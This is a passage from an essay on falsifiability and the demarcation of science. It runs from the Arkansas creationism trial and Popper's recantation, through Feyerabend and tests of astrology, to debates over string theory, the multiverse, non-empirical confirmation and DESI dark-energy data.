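The second is tentativeness. "Tentative" and "dogmatic" describe how someone holds a statement, so a statement can't itself be either. Laudan added that creationists had changed their views over the years, and that scientists hold some beliefs they would be very slow to give up. Ruse had admitted in court that individual scientists become attached to theories, and gave the example of Louis Agassiz, the Harvard naturalist who rejected evolution until he died. But Ruse said the scientific community need not share such attachments.

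Laudan also attacked the requirement about natural law, because scientists often establish that something happens long before they can explain it by a law. Newton could not say what caused gravity, and Darwin argued for natural selection without knowing the laws of heredity it depends on.

The history of geology supports Laudan on the first two points. Adam Sedgwick, a clergyman who taught geology at Cambridge, once believed that a worldwide flood had laid down the gravels found across much of Europe. He changed his mind as others showed that the gravels were of different ages, and in 1831 he used his last address as president of the Geological Society to "read my recantation". Morris made much the same claim about a flood but was not willing to give it up. R. G. A. Dolby, reviewing the usual criteria for science in the journal *Zygon*, also notes that creation science resembles important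 orthodox science of the eighteenth century. He concludes that the criteria do not force a clear decision about it, though he thinks its supporters may be guilty of pious fraud for concealing how tentative it is.

### Ruse's reply

Laudan wanted the court to ask whether the evidence for evolution was stronger than the evidence for creation, without deciding what counts as science. Ruse replied the same year that the Constitution forbids schools to teach religion but not bad science, so the court had to tell the two apart.

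In *Creationism on Trial*, written almost twenty years after the case, the philosopher Graham Oppy shows that this is not quite right. Overton had already found that the Act would advance religion, and needed only to show that it had no other worthwhile effect. Finding that creation science is very bad science would have shown this equally well. The Act's religious purpose would also have been enough to strike it down, however science is defined. Oppy thinks that Overton and Laudan largely talked past each other. Laudan read the five features as a strict definition that every scientific theory must meet and nothing else can. Oppy reads them as a rough description of good scientific practice, which can sensibly include people's attitudes.

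Ruse's other reply was also about attitudes. He said the claim that the Earth is flat is falsifiable if the person making it will accept contrary evidence, such as ships whose masts appear over the horizon before their hulls. It is unfalsifiable if that person dismisses every such observation as an optical illusion. He called the creationists' doctrines "truly unfalsifiable" in the same sense, because the creationists would not give up their belief in the Flood whatever anyone found.

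This reasoning uses "falsifiable" in two senses. By Popper's logical criterion, the flat-Earther's statement is falsifiable, and false, however he behaves. His behaviour breaks Popper's rules of conduct. If Overton had separated the two, as Popper did with Marxism, he could have kept his remarks about people who will not change their conclusions and dropped the claim that their statements are untestable. Laudan would still have objected that some scientists are just as unwilling to change their conclusions, but no scientific society makes its members swear not to.

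### Popper on natural selection

The state's lawyer asked Ruse how the requirement that science be falsifiable fit with Popper's own view of Darwinism. In his 1974 intellectual autobiography, Popper had written that Darwinism is "not a testable scientific theory" but a metaphysical research programme, a possible framework for testable theories. The difficulty was the phrase "survival of the fittest". If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then it is true by definition that the fittest leave the most offspring, and no observation could contradict it. Popper still thought Darwinism invaluable, for example in explaining how bacteria become resistant to penicillin.

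In a lecture at Cambridge in November 1977, published in 1978, he said he had changed his mind about whether natural selection is testable, and was glad of the chance "to make a recantation". Biologists can state the theory so that it is not true by definition. The strict version, on which natural selection produced every feature of every living thing, is testable and turns out to be false. The peacock's tail, for example, makes the bird easier to catch but evolved because peahens prefer it, a process Darwin called sexual selection. Some other features spread by chance.

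The case against creationism's strongest debating point had been in print for three years when Ruse took the stand, but he knew only part of it. In another section of the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's transcript, he says that Popper had begun to "equivocate". When the lawyer asks whether Popper has changed his mind, Ruse answers that he doesn't know and that Popper is an old man. Popper was 79 at the time and continued to publish for more than a decade.

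Act 590 listed the *insufficiency* of natural selection and mutation as part of creation science and their *sufficiency* as part of evolution science. Ruse testified that most evolutionists would be happier with the first statement, since they recognise other causes of change. Biologists argued constantly about those causes, but their arguments did not cast doubt on the shared ancestry of living things.

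Popper publicly corrected his own mistake, as he asked scientists to do. But the episode is also a reason for courts not to use his criterion. He had applied it for years to one of the most important theories in biology and got the wrong answer, because whether a theory is testable depends on how one states it.

### Intelligent design in Dover

In 1987 the US Supreme Court struck down a similar law in Louisiana. Creationists who were then preparing a school textbook replaced "creation" with "design" in their drafts without changing the substance. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, adopted a policy under which biology students would hear that Darwin's theory "is not a fact" and that intelligent design offered another explanation. Eleven parents sued. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005) Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design is not science and that the school could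 not teach it.

Robert Pennock, the parents' philosophical witness, reports in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?* (2009) that he had advised their lawyers to drop Ruse's list. They relied on what Pennock calls a "ballpark" distinction, which identifies a position as breaking a ground rule of science without defining science exactly. They did not use falsifiability or tentativeness as tests. The ground rule was methodological naturalism, the practice of looking only for natural explanations. Jones accepted this rule. He also found that the design argument wrongly treated evidence against evolution as evidence for design, and that scientists had refuted its criticisms of evolution.

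Pennock's approach avoids Laudan's objection that dogmatism is a trait of people, but it invites a different charge of dogma, because its rule excludes supernatural explanations before anyone has looked at the evidence. The Dover school board's lawyers made this complaint, arguing that refusing to rule out such explanations was "the essence of scientific inquiry".

The best defence of the rule is that scientists learned it from experience. Newton thought that God might occasionally have to correct the planets' orbits, but later astronomers found that they did not need this assumption. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and two colleagues argued in 2010 that naturalism should be provisional in this way, because researchers can test a supernatural claim when it is specific enough. In a trial published in 2006, for instance, strangers prayed for some of 1,802 heart patients. Among patients who did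 not know whether anyone was praying for them, those who were prayed for had about as many complications as those who were not. Intelligent design is harder to test because its supporters will not say what the designer wanted or could do. A court can point out this fault in the claim without forbidding anyone to mention the supernatural.

### Feyerabend's charge

Paul Feyerabend, who had been due to answer Kuhn at the London colloquium of 1965, argued in a talk published in 1975 as "How to Defend Society Against Science" that science had become as rigid as the religious authority it replaced. He thought it had been a liberating force in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when it broke the hold of the Church. But now, he said, schools taught scientific "facts" as they had once taught religious ones, and society revered the judgment of scientists as it had once revered that of bishops.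 He wanted to separate state and science as America separates state and church.

He argued that science could deserve its special position only because of its method or its results. He thought he had shown that successful scientists follow no single method. He also argued that other traditions had produced results, and that science looked unrivalled partly because its rivals never got a fair chance. His favourite example was China, where the government revived traditional medicine in the 1950s against the wishes of doctors trained in Western science.

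Paul Feyerabend gave "three cheers" to fundamentalists in California who had got an account of Genesis into textbooks, though he expected they would be as oppressive as scientists if they ran society. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he proposed that elected committees of laymen should examine whether evolution is as well established as biologists claim. He admired jury trials, in which ordinary people watch lawyers expose the weaknesses of experts.

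In Arkansas, laymen examined creation science both in the legislature and in court. The elected legislators spent fifteen minutes on it. A judge with no scientific training then listened to cross-examination for nine days, and creation science did badly. Feyerabend could reply that the judge had to apply a constitution that keeps churches out of schools but lets science in. That describes American law fairly, but it does not explain why the state's own witnesses could not defend a young Earth.

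### The 186 scientists

He had a better case against the opponents of astrology. In its September/October 1975 issue, the American magazine *The Humanist* printed "Objections to Astrology", a statement signed by 186 scientists, 18 of them Nobel laureates. They warned the public that astrology has no scientific foundation, and said it was "simply a mistake" to imagine that forces from the stars and planets at birth could shape a person's future.

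Feyerabend compared the statement unfavourably with the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century handbook for prosecuting witches. He said the *Malleus* at least showed knowledge of its subject and set out its opponents' arguments. Some of the Nobel laureates declined to be interviewed by the BBC about astrology because they had never studied it. Feyerabend did not defend newspaper horoscopes, which he thought a caricature of older and more interesting ideas. He objected to people publicly condemning something they knew nothing about and offering their number and their prizes in place of reasons.

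This is unfair to one of the organisers, the astronomer Bart Bok, who had published a critical study of astrology in 1941 and wrote an article to accompany the statement. But most readers would have remembered the 186 names, and Bok's arguments, if they were sound, did not need 185 other signatures to support them.

The astronomer Carl Sagan refused to sign the statement. He thought that astrology had no validity whatever, but he found the statement's tone authoritarian and explained why in a letter to the magazine. The signers had complained that astrology began in superstition, and Sagan pointed out that chemistry and medicine did too. They had also speculated about why people believe in astrology, which has no bearing on whether it is true. Nobody could think of a mechanism by which planets might influence character, but geologists had once wrongly rejected continental drift for the same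 reason. Sagan would have signed a statement that described and refuted astrologers' claims.

### Carlson's test

Shawn Carlson, a young physicist in California, published such a refutation in *Nature* in 1985. He asked astrologers what they could do and then tested whether they could do it. Astrologers recommended by a national astrological organisation helped him design the experiment and approved the personality questionnaire. Twenty-eight astrologers took part. For each of 116 birth charts, the astrologer received three personality profiles, one of the chart's subject and two of strangers. Neither the astrologers nor the experimenters dealing with them knew which was which.

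Guessing would be right a third of the time. The astrologers had predicted that they would be right at least half the time, which means 58 charts. They got 40, or 34 per cent. If their true success rate had been a half, this result would have fallen short of it by

$$\frac{58-40}{\sqrt{116 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 3.3$$

standard deviations, which happens by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Carlson also asked volunteers to pick out the astrologers' description of themselves from among three. They did no better than chance, but he gave this less weight, because the volunteers could not reliably recognise their own questionnaire profiles either.

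Critics argued that this last result undermined the whole experiment, because if people can't recognise themselves in the profiles, perhaps nobody could match the profiles to anything. The psychologist Hans Eysenck doubted that the questionnaire was suitable. In 2009 another psychologist, Suitbert Ertel, reanalysed the figures and argued that Carlson should have counted the astrologers' second choices, since he had asked for them. The astrologers ranked the right profile first 40 times and second 46 times, a total of 86 against the 77 expected by chance. Guessing would do as well about one time in twenty.

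Ertel's count is a weak reason to reopen the question. He chose it after the results were known, a practice that produces false positives. The pattern would also be strange for a real skill, since astrologers who could read character from a chart ought to rank the right profile first more often than second. The reanalysis does not support the prediction that astrologers would pick the right profile half the time. The complaint about the questionnaire is more reasonable, but it would have been stronger if astrologers had made it before they took the test. Someone who still believes in astrology can repeat the experiment with a better questionnaire, but will have to say in advance what score would count as failure.

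### What has to come before exclusion

Carlson's test came ten years after the statement. The signers were right about astrology, as most physicists were right about Miller, but they had given the public little it could check. A biologist who rejects astrology can rely on other people's work instead of testing it herself, but she needs to be able to say who examined the claim and what they found.

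Marianne Wilson ran the science curriculum for Arkansas's largest school district. Its board had voted to teach creation science before Act 590 became law. Wilson had barely heard of creation science, so she and a committee of science teachers read nearly everything creationists had published. She also consulted university professors and went to a workshop led by a member of the Institute for Creation Research. The committee concluded unanimously that creation science was religion. When the board told her to write a teaching guide anyway, she could not find a single genuinely scientific article that supported the Act's definition, and had to use material such as a *Reader's Digest* piece about atomic clocks. Overton found her evidence especially convincing because she had started with an open mind.

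He also addressed the complaint that closed-minded journals excluded creationists. No witness could produce a paper that a journal had refused. Eugenie Scott and Henry Cole later surveyed the editors of 68 journals and reported in 1985 that only about 18 of some 135,000 submissions had argued for creationism. Ritchie's team, by contrast, could show the rejection letter for their paper on precognition.

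How much work people must do before excluding a claim depends on what they want to exclude it from. Kitcher (1982), in *Not Every Idea Deserves Equal Time*, attacks the creationists' appeal to fairness, which has force only if both sides have an equal case. A school has a few hours a week for biology and must leave out nearly everything, including good research that is too new or too difficult, so it can reasonably wait until an idea has persuaded specialists. A journal has less excuse for refusing to consider an idea, and a government that forbids people to investigate one would need a far better reason than that experts think it false. Overton's injunction stopped Arkansas from enforcing Act 590, but Morris and his colleagues remained free to date rocks, and any geologist could have checked their results.

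## String theory and the multiverse: falsifiability called a dogma

The plaintiffs in Arkansas used the demand for testability against outsiders, but physicists also use it against each other. Some say that string theory and the multiverse are not science because nobody can test them. Others reply that falsifiability has become a dogma, a rule that people enforce without asking whether it suits the subject.

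### Why nobody has tested them

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny strands and loops of energy, which vibrate in more dimensions than the three we see. Each kind of vibration would look like a different particle, and one of these particles would carry gravity, so a single theory might cover every force. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, calls it the most popular candidate for a "theory of everything", 58 years after it first appeared. But the strings would show up only at scales of about $10^{-33}$ centimetres. Probing smaller distances takes higher energies, and reaching this scale would take about $10^{19}$ GeV, a million billion times what the Large Hadron Collider at CERN supplies.

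String theorists also expect supersymmetry, which gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. The LHC has found no partners, but the theory does not fix their masses, so they may be too heavy for the LHC to produce.

Another difficulty is the number of solutions. The extra dimensions must curl up too small to see, and the way they curl determines which particles and forces exist. Theorists had hoped for a unique solution that matched our world, but in the early 2000s they began to think there might be some $10^{500}$. *Data vs theory* quotes the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a persistent critic, who thinks having so many solutions probably destroys any hope of predicting anything. If existing measurements ruled out all but one solution in $10^{200}$, $10^{300}$ would remain, probably enough to fit almost any result of the next experiment.

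Many cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In many versions, inflation stops in some regions and continues in others, which produces a multiverse of separate "bubbles". Each bubble might be described by a different solution of string theory. We can't see the other bubbles because light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach us. If one had collided with ours early on, it would have left a circular mark on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists have looked for such marks without finding any, but this rules out only the versions in which collisions are common.

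### Susskind and Carroll against the rule

Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, welcomed the theory's huge number of solutions because of an argument Steven Weinberg published in 1987. Weinberg considered the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which is vastly smaller than physicists would expect. If it varies from bubble to bubble, observers will find themselves only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. Weinberg inferred that it should be close to the observational limit of the time and not exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which a small positive constant would explain.

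Critics called this kind of reasoning unfalsifiable. *The Cosmic Landscape*, Woit's review of Susskind's 2005 book of the same name, quotes Susskind's complaint about the "pontification" of the "Popperazi". Susskind had heard so many important ideas called unfalsifiable that he suspected no idea had great merit without being called that. The joke proves little, since people also call worthless ideas unfalsifiable. Woit objects that Weinberg's argument gets the size of the constant wrong by a factor of at least ten to a hundred.

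The physicist Sean Carroll argued this more carefully in *Falsifiability* (2014), his answer to a survey asking which scientific idea was ready for retirement. He nominated Popper's criterion, which he called a "blunt instrument". He argued that other universes either exist or don't, and that refusing to consider them because of a rule laid down in advance is unscientific. He wanted theories instead to make definite claims about the world and to be judged by how well they account for the data.

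Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, distinguished five degrees of testability:

1. Nobody can even imagine a result that would contradict the theory.
2. We can imagine a test but could never carry it out, such as looking beyond our horizon.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, such as building an accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. Feasible tests can rule out some versions of the theory but not others.
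5. A feasible test could refute the theory outright.

Carroll puts the general idea of a multiverse at 2 and the versions with bubble collisions at 4. He thinks the important division is between 1 and 2, because only theories in the first group contain no claim that could be true. Woit answered, in a post also called *Beyond Falsifiability*, that Carroll was grouping different theories under one name. Some models predict visible collisions and are wrong, and others predict nothing visible and are untestable. This is a fair warning against treating the second kind as testable because the first is.

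### Ellis and Silk's defence

The mathematician and cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk replied to such arguments in *Nature*. In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), they ask supporters of a theory what evidence would persuade them that it is wrong and lead them to abandon it. If there is none, they say, the theory isn't scientific. They list elegant ideas that failed, such as Lord Kelvin's proposal that atoms are vortices, and worry that exempting theories from testing would help pseudoscientists.

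They also say that the multiverse could explain any observed value of the cosmological constant. This is an exaggeration. If every value that allows galaxies were equally likely, astronomers could have found one a million times below the upper limit, which would have been a one-in-a-million coincidence. But this calculation depends on how common each value is, and cosmologists have not agreed on how to count regions in an infinite multiverse. A defender could therefore change the counting rule after seeing the result.

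### What Popper asked for

Both sides attribute views to Popper that he did not hold. Carroll describes him as requiring predictions that people can falsify "unambiguously", and as hoping that once scientists had eliminated the false theories, what was left would be the truth. He then cites Neptune, Mercury and OPERA as counterexamples. Popper denied that anyone can conclusively refute a theory, and never took a theory's survival as proof that it was true. Carroll grants that Popper only wanted theories to be falsifiable "in principle".

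On that reading, string theory could count as falsifiable once someone states it completely. If a galaxy-sized accelerator found point-like particles at the relevant energy, the result would contradict the theory, and Popper's logical criterion does not require that anyone be able to build the machine. But string theory has passed no severe test of its own, so it has no corroboration. Carroll's defence shows at most that it is falsifiable, while critics mainly complain that people trust it without tests.

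The bare claim that a region with different physics exists somewhere is harder to accommodate, because no search can refute it, just as no search can refute "there are white ravens". *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) offers a way round this by treating the multiverse as a prediction of falsifiable theories rather than as a theory itself. Physicists similarly accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole, although nobody could return to report on it. The comparison holds only if observations test the part of the theory that implies the unseen regions. Observations of the microwave background may support inflation without showing whether the laws of physics differ from one bubble to another.

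If the multiverse fails the falsifiability criterion, Popper would have called it metaphysics, but he did not think scientists should stop thinking about metaphysical ideas. In 1934 he wrote that scientific discovery is probably impossible without faith in speculative and sometimes hazy ideas, such as early atomism. He proposed his criterion as a convention, and it did not determine how journals should classify papers or whom universities should employ. Ellis and Silk added those consequences by suggesting that editors could move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that institutes could rethink its dominance.

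### Dawid's argument from missing rivals

Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science who trained as a physicist, tried to explain why string theorists trust a theory that has passed no direct test. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three arguments. The first is that physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none. The second is that earlier theories in the field that also lacked alternatives, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, usually succeeded. The third is that a theory devised for one problem unexpectedly solves others. String theory, for example, began as an account of the strong nuclear force and turned out to include gravity.

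Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the first argument into the language of probability. Let $T$ be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations in its domain, and $F$ the fact that nobody has found an alternative. Let $Y$ be the unknown number of alternatives that fit the data and the accepted constraints. Their proof then depends on four main assumptions:

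1. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely scientists are to find none.
2. The fewer there are, the more likely it is that the theory they did find is right.
3. $F$ bears on $T$ only by telling us something about $Y$.
4. Nobody is certain in advance what $Y$ is.

Failing to find rivals therefore makes a small $Y$ more probable, which in turn makes the theory more probable:

$$P(T \mid F) > P(T)$$

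The proof does not say how much more probable, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that string theory has no rivals, and that otherwise it has many. Give it a 0.5 chance of being right if there are none, since the true theory may break one of the accepted constraints, and a 0.05 chance if there are many. That makes 0.14 overall. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the problem is too hard for today's physicists, who would then find no rivals in any case. If it is not too hard and there are many rivals, they will miss them all only a tenth of the time. Then

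$$P(F) = 0.2 + 0.8\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.64$$

$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.55 \times 0.05}{0.64} \approx 0.19$$

The theory's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.19, but the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Dawid and his colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

In his 2017 paper Dawid therefore relies on the three arguments together. Past successes suggest that theories without known rivals do in fact have few. If that record raises the starting chance of no rivals from 0.2 to 0.6, string theory's probability starts at 0.32 and ends at 0.38. Most of the support now comes from the record, so it matters whether string theory belongs with the earlier successes. Dawid admits that this is "particularly tricky", because string theory is much harder and less well understood. Another difference is that the Higgs boson was part of a theory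 that experimenters had tested for decades at nearby energies.

### Rovelli and other critics

In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli objects first to the word "confirm". He points out that in this branch of probability theory, any evidence that raises a claim's probability, however slightly, "confirms" it, so seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. Scientists normally use the word for theories they can rely on, and Rovelli fears that the technical usage hides the difference between the two meanings. Dawid agreed the next year that only strong empirical testing can be conclusive, and said that no non-empirical argument had ever been conclusive in any science. Ellis and Silk were therefore wrong to say that he wanted people to take string theory as valid.

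Rovelli's second, more fundamental objection is that any theory lacks alternatives if one makes the right assumptions. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory whose supporters also call it the only game in town, given their own assumptions. The example above gave string theory a 0.5 chance of being right if it has no rivals, and this objection is a reason to lower that figure.

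He also lists predictions by string theorists that failed, including a negative cosmological constant, black holes at CERN and supersymmetric particles at the LHC. He is right that each failure should reduce confidence, since a success would have raised it, but the reduction may be small. If supersymmetric particles had a 0.3 chance of appearing at the LHC with string theory and 0.2 without it, their absence would lower the probability of string theory only from 0.5 to 0.47. The "dramatic" fall that Rovelli claims would be justified only if string theory had implied much more strongly that the LHC would find them. For the same reason, finding them would not have supported the theory much.

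Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who is not already convinced. Dawid and his co-authors had already argued that only a "dogmatic" sceptic could be certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. Here "dogmatic" describes an attitude of certainty that no evidence could change. But a sceptic can avoid such certainty and still barely change her mind. If she gives the absence of rivals a 1 per cent chance and keeps the other numbers, the argument raises her confidence from 5.5 to 5.8 per cent. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that more generous starting values are plausible in a successful field, though critics such as Woit would deny that string theory is one.

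### Dark energy as a test

Since 2024 physicists have had new data to compare with some ideas from string theory. Dark energy is the name for whatever is accelerating the expansion of the universe. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, $w$, is always exactly −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps millions of galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded, and its results suggest that dark energy may be weakening.

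In 2025, DESI's measurements combined with the cosmic microwave background and one set of supernovae disagreed with constant dark energy by 4.2 standard deviations. After astronomers recalibrated the supernovae, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) put the figure at 3 to 3.5. According to *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), DESI's data alone do not significantly favor changing dark energy. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, nevertheless says in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Particle physicists would wait for 5 standard deviations before claiming a discovery, and OPERA's faster-than-light neutrino result, which reached 6, turned out to be a measurement error.

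The connection with string theory comes from the "swampland" conjectures, which are proposed rules about which theories can be combined with quantum gravity. Suppose that dark energy is the energy $V$ of a field $\phi$ that is slowly rolling downhill. One conjecture requires the slope to be steep enough:

$$\frac{|V'|}{V} \ge c$$

The conjecture says only that $c$ is roughly 1 in natural units. A cosmological constant has no slope, so it violates the conjecture. A later version makes an exception for fields near the top of a hill in their potential. A related conjecture gives definite numbers, about 1.41 for extreme values of the field and an average of about 0.82 elsewhere.

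Anchordoqui and Lüst (2026), in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal*, compare these numbers with models fitted to the data. Two typical fits give slopes of about 0.7 to 0.8, which violate the stricter bound but agree with the weaker one within the errors. Anchordoqui and Lüst then describe a field whose slope is about 0.8 now and 1.41 in the extreme case. This combination is consistent, but they chose it after seeing the fit, so the agreement is weak evidence for the conjectures.

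With a steady slope of 0.8, $w$ should be about −0.9 today, so a future measurement that finds it within 0.01 of −1 would refute that model. The conjecture itself could survive, because it limits only the average slope. Gravitational waves from inflation provide a stronger test of the conjecture. It implies that they are far too weak for any planned experiment to detect, so detecting them would contradict it, at least in the standard picture of inflation.

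Anchordoqui and Lüst also discuss a proposal that one extra dimension is micrometres across. Gravity would then be stronger than Newton's law predicts at such distances. Laboratory tests have ruled out a deviation with a range above about 30 or 40 micrometres, depending on the dimension's shape. *Landscapes at Colliders* (2025) proposes a multiverse model with new particles light enough for colliders to produce.

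So some versions are now refutable, but string theory as a whole is not. Nobody has derived the swampland conjectures from string theory, and many string theorists think the theory allows a positive cosmological constant, as Susskind's version of the multiverse requires. If dark energy proves constant, string theorists can keep the theory and drop the conjecture. If it is changing, other string theorists will say they expected it. Even a clear change would be open to dispute, because DESI measures distances and expansion rates. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) points out that inferring a changing $w$ for a real substance requires further assumptions about gravity.

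### Blocking research or withholding acceptance

Neither Popper's criterion by itself nor Rovelli's demand for empirical evidence stops anyone from working on string theory. Rovelli asks only that people not treat a tentative theory as established, and his own theory has had just as little direct testing. Carroll expects that physicists may still give the multiverse a probability anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 a century from now, and withholding acceptance for that long is hardly dogmatic.

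Ellis and Silk's practical proposals go further. A new journal category would change little, but taking posts away from string theorists could prevent research. Dawid's own premises still provide a good argument for some redistribution. Failing to find alternatives is evidence for string theory only if enough people have looked for them, and fewer will look if most of the jobs go to string theorists. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) warns that string theorists may use Dawid's arguments to justify their dominance. That would be circular, because their dominance helps explain why rival theories are scarce.

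This is a reason to fund rival theories rather than set a deadline for string theory. If a university had ended its string theory research in 1990 because nobody could test the theory, it would have lost the people who worked out the bounds that physicists are now comparing with DESI's data.
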